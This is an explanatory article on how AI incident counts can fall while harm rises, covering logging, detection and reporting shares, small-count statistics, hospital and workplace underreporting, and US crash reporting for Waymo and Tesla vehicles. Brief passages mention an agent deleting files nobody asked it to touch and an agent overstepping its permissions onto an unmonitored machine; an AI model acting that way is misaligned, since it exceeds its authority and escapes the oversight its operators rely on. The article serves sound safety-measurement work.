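# Why falling incident counts can mislead as safety metrics for AI systems

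## What an incident count measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside what its operator had authorised. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is an incident, and so is a software agent deleting files nobody asked it to touch. The details of the definition vary between organisations, so a count means little without the definition used. Companies tally incidents on internal dashboards, regulators collect reports from the firms they oversee, and volunteers gather cases from the news. The practice comes from older fields such as aviation, where investigators keep public records of what went wrong so that others can avoid it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how those aviation records inspired the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI failures.

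A falling incident count is sometimes good news, but a raw count combines at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the system is used, and how often it does harm per unit of use (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). People who ask whether a system is getting safer usually want to know about the last of these. The count can fall by almost a third while harm per unit of use rises, if reporting or use declines enough.

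### Five factors in one number

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm in a period, such as the number of miles driven, conversations held, or agent runs completed. When analysts count exposure in individual decisions or actions that the system made or shaped, it is called the system's decision volume. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, and the measure of exposure used in that division is the denominator.

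Three more quantities lie between an incident and the record of it. Logging coverage is the share of the system's activity that the operator records in enough detail for someone to find an incident there. Detection sensitivity is the share of true incidents within the logged activity that a detector or a human reviewer catches. The reporting share is the share of those detected incidents that someone writes down or discloses. What comes out at the end is the recorded count, the number of incidents that reach a dashboard or database, as distinct from the number that happened:

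expected recorded count = exposure × incident rate × logging coverage × detection sensitivity × reporting share

The formula gives an expected count because the actual count varies around this value by chance. It also assumes that reviewers have removed false alarms; a detector that raises many of them needs a further correction.

Reporting delay, the time between an incident and its entry in the record, also makes recent periods look safer than they were. Suppose a company eventually records 100 incidents for every quarter, 60 before the quarter ends and 40 during the next one. A chart drawn on the last day of any quarter will show a 40% fall from the previous quarter, even though the company's systems haven't changed.

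A single incident count gives one equation with five unknowns. For example, an operator might record 96 incidents from 12 million actions. If it logged everything, detected 80% of incidents and recorded every detection, the incident rate was 10 per million actions. If it logged half its activity, detected 80% of the incidents in it and recorded 80% of those detections, the rate was 25 per million. If it logged only a fifth of its activity, with the same 80% detection and recording shares, the rate was 62.5 per million. Statistical analysis of the count alone cannot show which rate is correct, so someone has to find out how much was logged, detected and recorded.

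In a hypothetical company, agents do more work and fail more often in the second quarter than in the first. That quarter, the company also trims its logs to save on storage and starts telling staff to report only the more serious events.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million actions) | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Incident rate (per million actions) | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
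| True incidents | 200 | 300 | 1.50 |
| Logging coverage | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Detection sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Reporting share | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Recorded count | 137 | 96 | 0.70 |
| Recorded count per million actions | 13.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 |

The dashboard shows a 30% fall. True incidents have risen by half.

Dividing the count by use, the obvious correction, makes it more misleading here. The recorded count per million actions drops from 13.7 to 8.0, a fall of 42%. Growth in use raised the raw count, while reduced logging and stricter filing lowered it. Dividing by use removes only the effect of growth, so a manager who asked for the rate would be more reassured than one who looked at the raw total.

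Dividing the count by the other shares as well gives the true number of incidents. In the first quarter the company captured 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68.4%, of its incidents, and 137 divided by 0.684 gives 200 incidents, or 20 per million actions. In the second quarter it captured 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 32%, and 96 divided by 0.32 gives 300, or 25 per million. When true incidents rise by half, the count still falls if the share captured drops by more than a third, and here it dropped by more than half.

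Detection sensitivity did not distort the comparison in this example because it stayed at 80%. A steady 40% would not have distorted it either, because a constant share cancels when an analyst compares two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute levels, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed. A good first question about a falling count is therefore what changed in the measurement, even when nobody knows how good the measurement was originally.

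Where the protocol did change, uncertainty about the share of incidents detected can make it impossible to tell whether the rate rose or fell. Suppose the company knows only that its detector catches between 60% and 90% of incidents. The corrected rate is then 18 to 27 per million in the first quarter and 22 to 33 in the second. If the same detector ran throughout, the rise is real, because the detector's sensitivity is the same in both quarters even though its value is unknown. If the company switched detectors in between, the ranges overlap enough that the rate could have risen or fallen. The company can narrow the ranges by having reviewers read a random sample of all activity, flagged or not, and comparing what they find with what the detector found. A rate estimated from such a sample is called a sampled prevalence.

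### When unlogged activity is different

Dividing by logging coverage assumes that unlogged actions go wrong as often as logged ones. In the second quarter, the company found its incidents in 6 million logged actions and had no data on the other 6 million, so the corrected total of 300 depends on that assumption.

That belief can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the unlogged work comes from customers who opt out of data retention and give their agents riskier jobs, with 60 incidents per million actions. The company's overall rate then rose from 24 per million in the first quarter to 42.5 in the second. Suppose instead that the engineers who trimmed the logs dropped the most routine traffic, with only 5 incidents per million. The overall rate then fell from 18.5 to 15. The company's records are identical in both cases, so it cannot tell from them whether its incident rate nearly doubled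 or fell by about a fifth.

Incident rates probably differ between logged and unlogged activity, because engineers choose what to log based on cost, privacy and risk, and each of these is somewhat related to how often things go wrong. For agents, the relationship between logging and failure can be even stronger, since an agent that oversteps its permissions may end up on a machine where nobody installed a monitor.

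The remedy is to choose which actions to log at random, so that the logged actions are a fair sample of all activity. The drawback is that a small sample will probably contain few incidents. A random 1% of the company's second-quarter activity is 120,000 actions, in which one would expect just three incidents.

### Small counts and chance

Small incident counts vary by chance even when the system doesn't change. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for rare, independent events. Under this model, a system that averages 16 incidents a quarter over the long run will have between 9 and 24 in about 95% of quarters.

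Suppose, then, that a company records 16 incidents in one quarter and 9 in the next, with equal exposure and unchanged logging, detection and reporting. The fall is 44%, and it would look splendid on a slide. To test it, imagine that the true rate never moved. Each of the 25 incidents was then equally likely to land in either quarter, like the toss of a fair coin, and the question becomes how often 25 tosses split at least as unevenly as 16 to 9. Counting splits in both directions, the answer is a probability of about 0.23. Nearly one time in four, chance alone would produce a change this large. (Where exposure differs, the coin becomes a biased one: with 10 million actions and then 12 million, each incident lands in the second quarter with probability 12/22.)

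The count would have to fall from 16 to 5 for this test to give a probability below the conventional 0.05. A fall from 160 to 90 is the same percentage drop as one from 16 to 9, but the test gives it a probability of only about 0.00001. The coin-toss model also understates how much small counts vary by chance, because it treats incidents as independent. One faulty software release can cause a dozen incidents at once, and such clustering makes both quiet and bad quarters more common than the model predicts.

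A significance test assesses only whether chance could plausibly explain a change. The invented company's fall from 137 to 96 recorded incidents is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01 even before any adjustment for the growth in use, but it was caused by a drop in recording rather than in incidents.

People are most tempted to read too much into an incident count of zero. If the true probability of an incident on each run is p, the probability of n runs without an incident is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest incident rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 10,000.

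The n in that formula counts only runs in which an incident would have been detected. If the company captures 32% of its incidents, as in the second quarter above, 10,000 clean runs count as only 3,200, and the bound rises to about 9 in 10,000. If nobody was watching, n is zero and the clean record provides no information. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one incident per million actions, an operator needs about 3 million actions without an incident, all effectively monitored.

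### From a harm to a database entry

An operator can at least inspect its own logs, but an outsider who relies on a public database sees only what has passed through more steps. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe those steps as a funnel with six filters. The funnel can be illustrated with one of their examples, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes.

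To be counted, a harm must first be detected, so it has to occur in a form that somebody can notice. A person whose bank refuses them a loan may not know that neighbours were refused too. Attribution requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure, but most applicants would blame the bank or themselves. Recording requires someone to create a record and the record to survive, which is doubtful if the bank replaces the model and deletes its scores. Disclosure requires the record to reach someone willing to report it, such as a claimant who can afford a lawyer or a journalist with time to spare. Capture requires the report to be added to the database, which is less likely if it is not in English. Finally, an editor must decide that the case is within scope, meaning that it fits the database's definition. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database defines an incident as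 an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. If a database stopped including near harms, it would hold fewer entries even if AI systems were no safer.

The filters roughly correspond to the three shares in the formula, with attribution and scope added, and their pass rates multiply as those shares do. If each of the six filters lets through 90% of cases, the database captures 53% of harms. If each lets through 80%, it captures 26%. A drop of ten percentage points at every stage would therefore halve the count, even though the change at any one stage would be too small for anyone there to remark on.

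The filters also favour some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues rate the chance of inclusion as high for acute, novel and dramatic events with articulate English-speaking victims, such as a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates or a chatbot reply that goes viral. Bias cases that people litigate have a moderate chance, and the postcode example has a low one. The count can therefore fall while total harm stays the same, if harm shifts from visible kinds to less visible ones. Novelty also wears off, so the hundredth chatbot scandal is a weaker news story than the first, however badly it harms people.

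### What hospitals found when they checked

Nobody has measured all six filters for AI. Medical researchers have come closer by reviewing patients' records and comparing the harm they found with what staff had reported. This comparison is useful because a hospital incident system produces numerators without denominators. A manager can learn from it that five patients fell out of bed last month, but not how many patients were at risk of falling or how many falls went unreported.

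The best measurement of how many harm events get recorded comes from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its reviewers examined 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2018, and found that 299 of them had experienced harm events. The office later asked hospitals whether they had captured these events, and 154 hospitals replied about 266 events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the events were absent from any incident-reporting or surveillance system, and that the office could not tell for another 16%. The most common reason, which applied to 46% of the missed events, was that staff had not considered what happened to be harm. For a further 18%, capturing such an event was not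 standard practice at the hospital.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examines how many captured events were reported outside the hospital. Of the 266 harm events that reviewers had confirmed, hospitals captured 94 (35%), and the rest were missed or unclear. Federal or state rules required an outside report for 15 of the 94, and hospitals reported 5, so about 2% of the confirmed events reached an outside authority. Most of the loss after capture was due to the rules, which did not require a report for 79 of the 94 events. Hospitals did not report the remaining ten, although the rules required it.

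Capture also changes over time. According to TechTarget, hospitals were missing 86% of events when the same office reviewed them in 2012. Capture thus rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%, depending on how one treats the unclear cases. If the two reviews are comparable, a hospital with the same amount of harm in both periods would have logged 2.5 to 3.6 times as many incidents in the later one. A board that judged by the count would have concluded that care had become far more dangerous. If the hospital then returned to its earlier reporting practices, its count would fall by 60% or more, even with no change in harm.

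Better reporting can make the hospital with fewer errors look less safe. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, measured medication errors at two large Sydney teaching hospitals by reviewing patient records and watching nurses give drugs, then checked which errors staff had detected and which they had reported. They saw a clinically important error, meaning one that could have harmed the patient, in 10.2% of drug administrations, and staff reported none of these, according to Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. Staff also failed to detect 78.1% of clinically important prescribing errors, according to a summary from NCAHS Libraries (2015). The hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, Westbrook told Hospital + Healthcare in *Medication Error Reporting Doesn't Indicate Patient Safety*.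 Two hospitals are too few to establish that more reports generally mean fewer errors, but they show that comparing report counts can rank hospitals in the wrong order.

Larger studies of English hospitals suggest that reporting rates are more closely related to how staff expect their employer to react than to how dangerous the hospital is. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, followed all acute hospitals in England over 18 months as they joined a national reporting system. Reporting rose steadily after hospitals joined. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in the staff survey and on risk management ratings. Reporting rates had no apparent link with standardised mortality, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its mix of patients.

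Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined a decade of data from the same national system, with nearly 5.9 million reports. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, an increase that worsening care in England could not plausibly explain. For 2011, the researchers divided each hospital's reports by its admissions, which gave a median of 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and compared the rates with staff survey answers. Rates were higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (a rank correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The correlation with mortality was −0.01. The most telling result may be that reporting rates had no significant correlation with whether staff had seen an incident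 in the past month (0.09). Admissions were a sound denominator, but the rates were still a poor measure of safety because dividing by admissions corrects for exposure and not for the share of incidents that staff report.

The correlations with culture are weak, though, and they don't justify the opposite conclusion, that more reports mean a safer place. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, a 2026 survey, found the reverse among individuals. Nurses who had filed more than 21 reports rated their unit's safety culture lower than several groups who had filed fewer or none, although the results only just reach statistical significance. A nurse may file many reports because managers welcome them or because a great deal goes wrong on the ward, and we can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

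### Workplace injuries: incentives and noise

Fear of punishment is a recurring reason people don't report incidents. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies a culture that penalises staff for reporting as a major deterrent. Employers in other industries have also tied bonuses and prizes to low injury counts, which gives everyone from the injured worker to the site manager a reason to leave an injury unreported.

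Occupational Health & Safety's *When Good Safety Numbers Hide Great Risks* collects figures on underreporting. In a 1999 case study of one workplace by Pransky and colleagues, over 85% of workers had symptoms they attributed to their jobs, but fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness in the previous year. Many of those symptoms would not count as injuries under any rule, but 30% of the workers had lost time or had their duties restricted, which is close to what American rules require employers to record. That is still at least six times the share who reported. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals and doubt that management would respond. In 2013, Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed apprentice carpenters and found that reporting was 50% less prevalent where workers faced discipline for reporting an injury. In terms of the formula, such an employer has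 halved its reporting share. If it introduced the policy this year, its injury count could halve even if just as many workers were hurt, and the managers responsible might well receive a safety bonus.

Even when incidents are reported honestly, chance affects the count. The standard American measure of workplace safety is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It is the number of injuries and illnesses that require time off, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hours worked are a good denominator because employers know how many hours they pay for. Even so, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* that TRIR is close to useless for comparing companies or judging one year against the next.

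A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours of work has a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the new interval runs from 0.55 to 7.29, which overlaps the first too much to show that the underlying risk changed. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 to one meaningful decimal place, yet many companies report two.

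Ten construction companies supplied monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked for 15 years, and the researchers fitted models to each company's history to see how well past rates predicted later ones. The best model matched the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they conclude that TRIR is "96% to 98% random". That percentage describes how often forecasts missed, and a monthly rate can be very hard to forecast even when some sites really are more dangerous than others. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. The article also gives the size of the data set as 3.26 trillion work hours, which looks like a mistake because it would require about 109 million full-time workers over 15 years, far more than ten construction companies employ. The confidence intervals do not depend on this figure.

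Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between a company's TRIR and its fatalities, and they warn against treating a decline in minor injuries as a sign that deaths have become less likely. However, SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites mining research from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health in which past injury counts from a very large data set did help to predict fatal events. The two findings may be compatible, because deaths are so much rarer than recordable injuries that a real connection could easily go undetected among ten companies and still be detectable across a whole industry.

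## Self-driving cars: crashes per mile

Dividing incidents by exposure works better for self-driving cars than for any other AI system, because crashes usually leave physical evidence, cars record how far they travel, and human drivers provide a comparison. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls autonomous vehicles the one AI domain where the denominator problem "largely does not exist", because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles. That claim is fair when cars are compared with hiring software or deepfakes, where nobody knows the amount of use. However, the US federal crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes, not miles. The best mileage figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage voluntarily. Even with good mileage figures, a comparison with human drivers depends heavily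 on what counts as a crash and who reports it.

### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The order applies only to companies NHTSA names in it, currently 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. These companies make or operate vehicles with either of two kinds of automation. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's taxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged, as with Ford's BlueCruise. The order covers a crash if it happened on a public road and one of these systems was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

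NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, sets the current thresholds. It defines a vulnerable road user as anyone not riding in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

| Type of crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
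| Airbag deployment only | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away only | Within five days, ADS and Level 2 | Within five days, ADS only |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly, however slight | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Crash known to several companies | Each reports it | Usually one reports it |

The main ADS crashes no longer recorded are those in which another vehicle hits the automated car and causes $1,000 of damage or less. NHTSA wanted to exclude these because the automated car is often stationary when hit, and the agency had found that such reports rarely led to an investigation. That makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, but it creates a break in the count unrelated to how well the cars drive.

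NHTSA hasn't changed the thresholds since. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it decided in May 2026 to keep the order as it is while it plans a regulation to make the requirements permanent. It rejected proposals to collect data on near misses and total fleet mileage. It also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make reporting trends harder to compare across versions of the order. The higher damage threshold had already made those comparisons harder.

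### How far the amendment moved the count

New NHTSA reporting rules took effect on June 16, 2025, and they would have reduced the number of crash reports even if the same cars had driven the same miles equally well before and after that date. NHTSA's figures don't show the size of that reduction. The agency used the new criteria and reports that companies filed under earlier versions of the order to project about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, but it doesn't show how many reports the same crashes would have produced under the old rules.

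Waymo estimates that 41% of the collisions it has reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A rule that excluded all of these minor collisions would reduce the count by roughly two fifths with no change in driving. The amendment excludes fewer, because Waymo must still report a gentle bump if its own car hit the other vehicle.

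*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated and human driving, started with 3,773 ADS filings from before and after the amendment. The researchers removed 437 superseded versions of reports and later merged another 363 filings that described a crash already in the data, so about 21% of the filings described no additional crash. The amendment ended much of the duplicate filing, and the number of rows in NHTSA's spreadsheet fell partly for that reason.

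In practice, growth in driving has hidden the effect. Vehicle stories make up a falling share of AI incident news, but the number of crashes in the federal files has grown quickly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* considered 2,450 incidents for comparison with human data ending in 2024, and 1,622 of them fell outside the period covered. Roughly twice as many incidents therefore came after 2024 as in all earlier years, even though companies had to report fewer kinds of crash for much of that time. Mengesha and colleagues cite an industry association's estimates that autonomous vehicles had driven 70 million miles in the United States by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

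The safest way to compare the two periods is to count only crashes that companies had to report under both sets of rules, such as those in which an airbag deployed. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes how it integrated the amended data, and its main results cover airbag deployments and injuries rather than minor damage.

Injuries may be a slightly less stable category than airbags, though. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order requires a report only when someone goes to hospital or the damage meets one of the conditions in the table. The order does not appear to require a report if, for example, another driver rear-ends a driverless taxi at low speed, causing $800 of damage and leaving a passenger with a sore neck that needs no hospital visit. Such cases are probably rare, and Waymo may report them anyway, but they would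 be front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes.

### Why NHTSA warns against ranking manufacturers

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure. A company with more crashes than another may simply have more vehicles driving many more miles. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, unsuited to "apples-to-apples" scorecards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems. A single report can be enough to open an investigation, but a comparison also requires the number of miles each system drove and some account of how difficult those miles were.

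Dividing crashes by miles driven would not correct for differences in how many crashes each company detects. Driverless taxis have many sensors and an operator monitoring them, so the company will usually know about a crash almost at once. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because its cars transmit crash data. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance, but one learns of 90 and the other of 20, the first will appear 4.5 times as dangerous per mile.

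Ford's experience shows how late a company can learn of crashes involving its own system. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, described two fatal BlueCruise crashes in its comments on the order, citing federal accident investigators. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks afterwards. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, when the investigators contacted it a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the process to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report crashes.

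NHTSA replied that a company's duty to report already begins with information from any source and in any form, including news stories and lawsuits. This definition of notice is broad, but it doesn't solve the problem Consumer Reports raised, because a company that receives no information still has nothing to report. Consumer Reports had also been disappointed in 2025 that the amendment left underreporting largely unaddressed.

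Estimating the missing mileage can introduce new errors. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 by an estimated 116 million miles, which gives 5.6 per million. It splits those miles among cities by each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This gives Austin 7.3 million miles for its 74 crashes, or about 10 per million, compared with 3 in Phoenix.

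But Austin is a newer and faster-growing market, so its share of recent miles was larger than its share of all the miles Waymo has driven. Waymo's published totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. The true mileage for the study period was probably well above 7.3 million, and if it was twice that figure, Austin's rate was about 5 per million miles. Using Waymo's own mileage figures, Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes of the company's five main markets. The insurance paper describes its mileage as an estimate and tests a range of totals, but changing the total doesn't correct how the miles are divided between cities.

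### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its June 2026 figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
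| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human benchmark as exact. Chance adds little error to the benchmark, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. The more serious concern is that the benchmark may be systematically too high or too low, which the intervals don't account for.

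Waymo derives its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. These steps matter because human crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could lower its raw crash rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the available human mileage is an annual average.

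A benchmark for human drivers can nearly double depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. This gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own vehicles involved in a crash should compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet that drove exactly as well as the average human would appear to crash almost 80% more often.

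Waymo's taxis sometimes travel empty, which might make them look safer because nobody inside can be hurt. Waymo says that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The similar reductions in airbag deployments and injuries support this. The rates are still per mile driven, so a rider who wanted the risk per trip would have to include the empty miles that the trip required.

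The serious-injury figures also show how reporting delays and small counts can produce an apparent trend. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at around 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) gave 94% at 220 million, and the latest figure is 95%. All three percentages are consistent with a total of three serious crashes at each date, which would mean that Waymo drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash. At the earlier rate, the expected number over that distance would be 1.8, and the probability of having none would be about one in six. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived, so the latest months may look better now than they will once all the reports are in.

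### Adjusting for crashes that humans do not report

Waymo must report even fairly minor collisions to NHTSA, whereas human drivers don't report many of theirs to police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the research body Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the unreported share at around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes. Some of these fall below the legal threshold for a report, and drivers leave others unreported to protect their insurance premiums.

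A careless comparison can therefore make Waymo look worse than human drivers, because it has 5.6 reported crashes per million miles and the national figure is 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a written test of whether a reasonable person would report a crash to the police, and 26.8% of the ADS crashes it checked passed or might pass. IIHS researchers had put the share at 21.6% for a similar set. If those shares applied to Waymo's recent crashes, its rate would be between 1.2 and 1.5 per million miles, less than half the human rate. This correction is rough because the national average includes rural roads and freeways and the amendment has already removed some of the mildest ADS crashes, but it shows that the comparison can reverse when both sides use the same definition.

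For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate instead. It assumes, based on a national estimate from NHTSA, that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The resulting human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67.

Without the adjustment for underreporting, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Allowing for chance, the unadjusted reduction would be between about 70% and 77%, which does not overlap with the adjusted range of 79% to 85%. Uncertainty about reporting therefore matters more here than uncertainty from the number of crashes. The reduction would fall from 90% to 85% in San Francisco and from 65% to 49% in Los Angeles. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. If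 it does, a single national figure would overstate Waymo's reduction in some cities and understate it in others.

Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. Police records probably miss some human crashes of these kinds, which would make Waymo's advantage larger than the published figures. These two unadjusted measures show reductions of 82% and 95%, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on the 32% figure.

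Minor crashes are much harder to compare. Waymo's explanatory notes give the unreported share of human property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for underreporting would mean multiplying police-reported crashes by 2.5 using the first figure or 3.3 using the second, which would make the human benchmark about a third higher. That uncertainty would make it hard to detect a small change in how well Waymo avoids collisions at parking speed.

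Independent researchers broadly agree with Waymo that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS reached that conclusion, but also concluded that comparing the two directly is impossible without laborious work to reconcile their crash reports.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

In its Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, and put the US average at one for about every 700,000 miles. A reader who saw only these figures could conclude that Autopilot makes driving nine times as safe.

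The distance between crashes depends first on what counts as a crash. Waymo's data give very different distances for the same cars.

| Definition of a crash | Waymo's miles per crash |
|---|---|
| Any crash reported to NHTSA | About 180,000 |
| Any reported injury | 1.5 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3.4 million |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | About 21 million |
| Serious injury or death | About 90 million |

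Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, so the fourth row comes closest to its definition. Comparing Tesla's 6.36 million miles per crash with the first row would suggest that Autopilot was about 35 times as safe as Waymo, while comparing it with the fourth would suggest that Waymo was three times as safe as Autopilot. The national average that Tesla cites has a related weakness because it comes from official crash statistics, which include many crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

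Equally safe cars can have different crash rates if they drive on different types of road. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose a car crashes once every 3 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, with or without the software. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on highways, the car will average 2.5 million miles between crashes with Autopilot and 1.25 million without it. The software would appear to halve the crash rate even though it had no effect. Waymo reduces this problem by excluding freeways from its benchmark and matching the benchmark to the places where its cars drive.

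Tesla drivers are supposed to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake, so a mile without a crash reflects the driver and the software together. Drivers may also switch the system off in difficult conditions, which would move the hardest miles into the manual total. Tesla partly addresses this by counting a crash against Autopilot if the system was active within five seconds of impact. NHTSA uses a 30-second window to allow for the handover and for confusion about who is in control, but neither window measures how many crashes the driver prevented.

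Waymo's taxis also get some human help, from remote staff who give the software information in unusual situations. Waymo cites an outside audit that found the programme consistent with industry practice. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that a remote operator who is actively steering is arguably a human driver, so it runs its analysis under two definitions. Waymo still differs greatly from Tesla, because nobody sits in a driverless Waymo ready to brake.

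Miles per crash is also a confusing unit for measuring improvement. In an example that Waymo quotes from a research checklist, one system travels a million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Crashes per million miles are easier to compare because halving the crashes over a given distance halves the rate.

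### What 275 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no worse than the American average, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it must drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

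Waymo has now passed that distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at more than 4 million miles a week it would have reached 275 million in early July. It appears to be the only American driverless fleet to have done so, since the whole industry had reached only 145 million a year earlier. Tesla's supervised cars have driven billions of miles, but with a human at the wheel.

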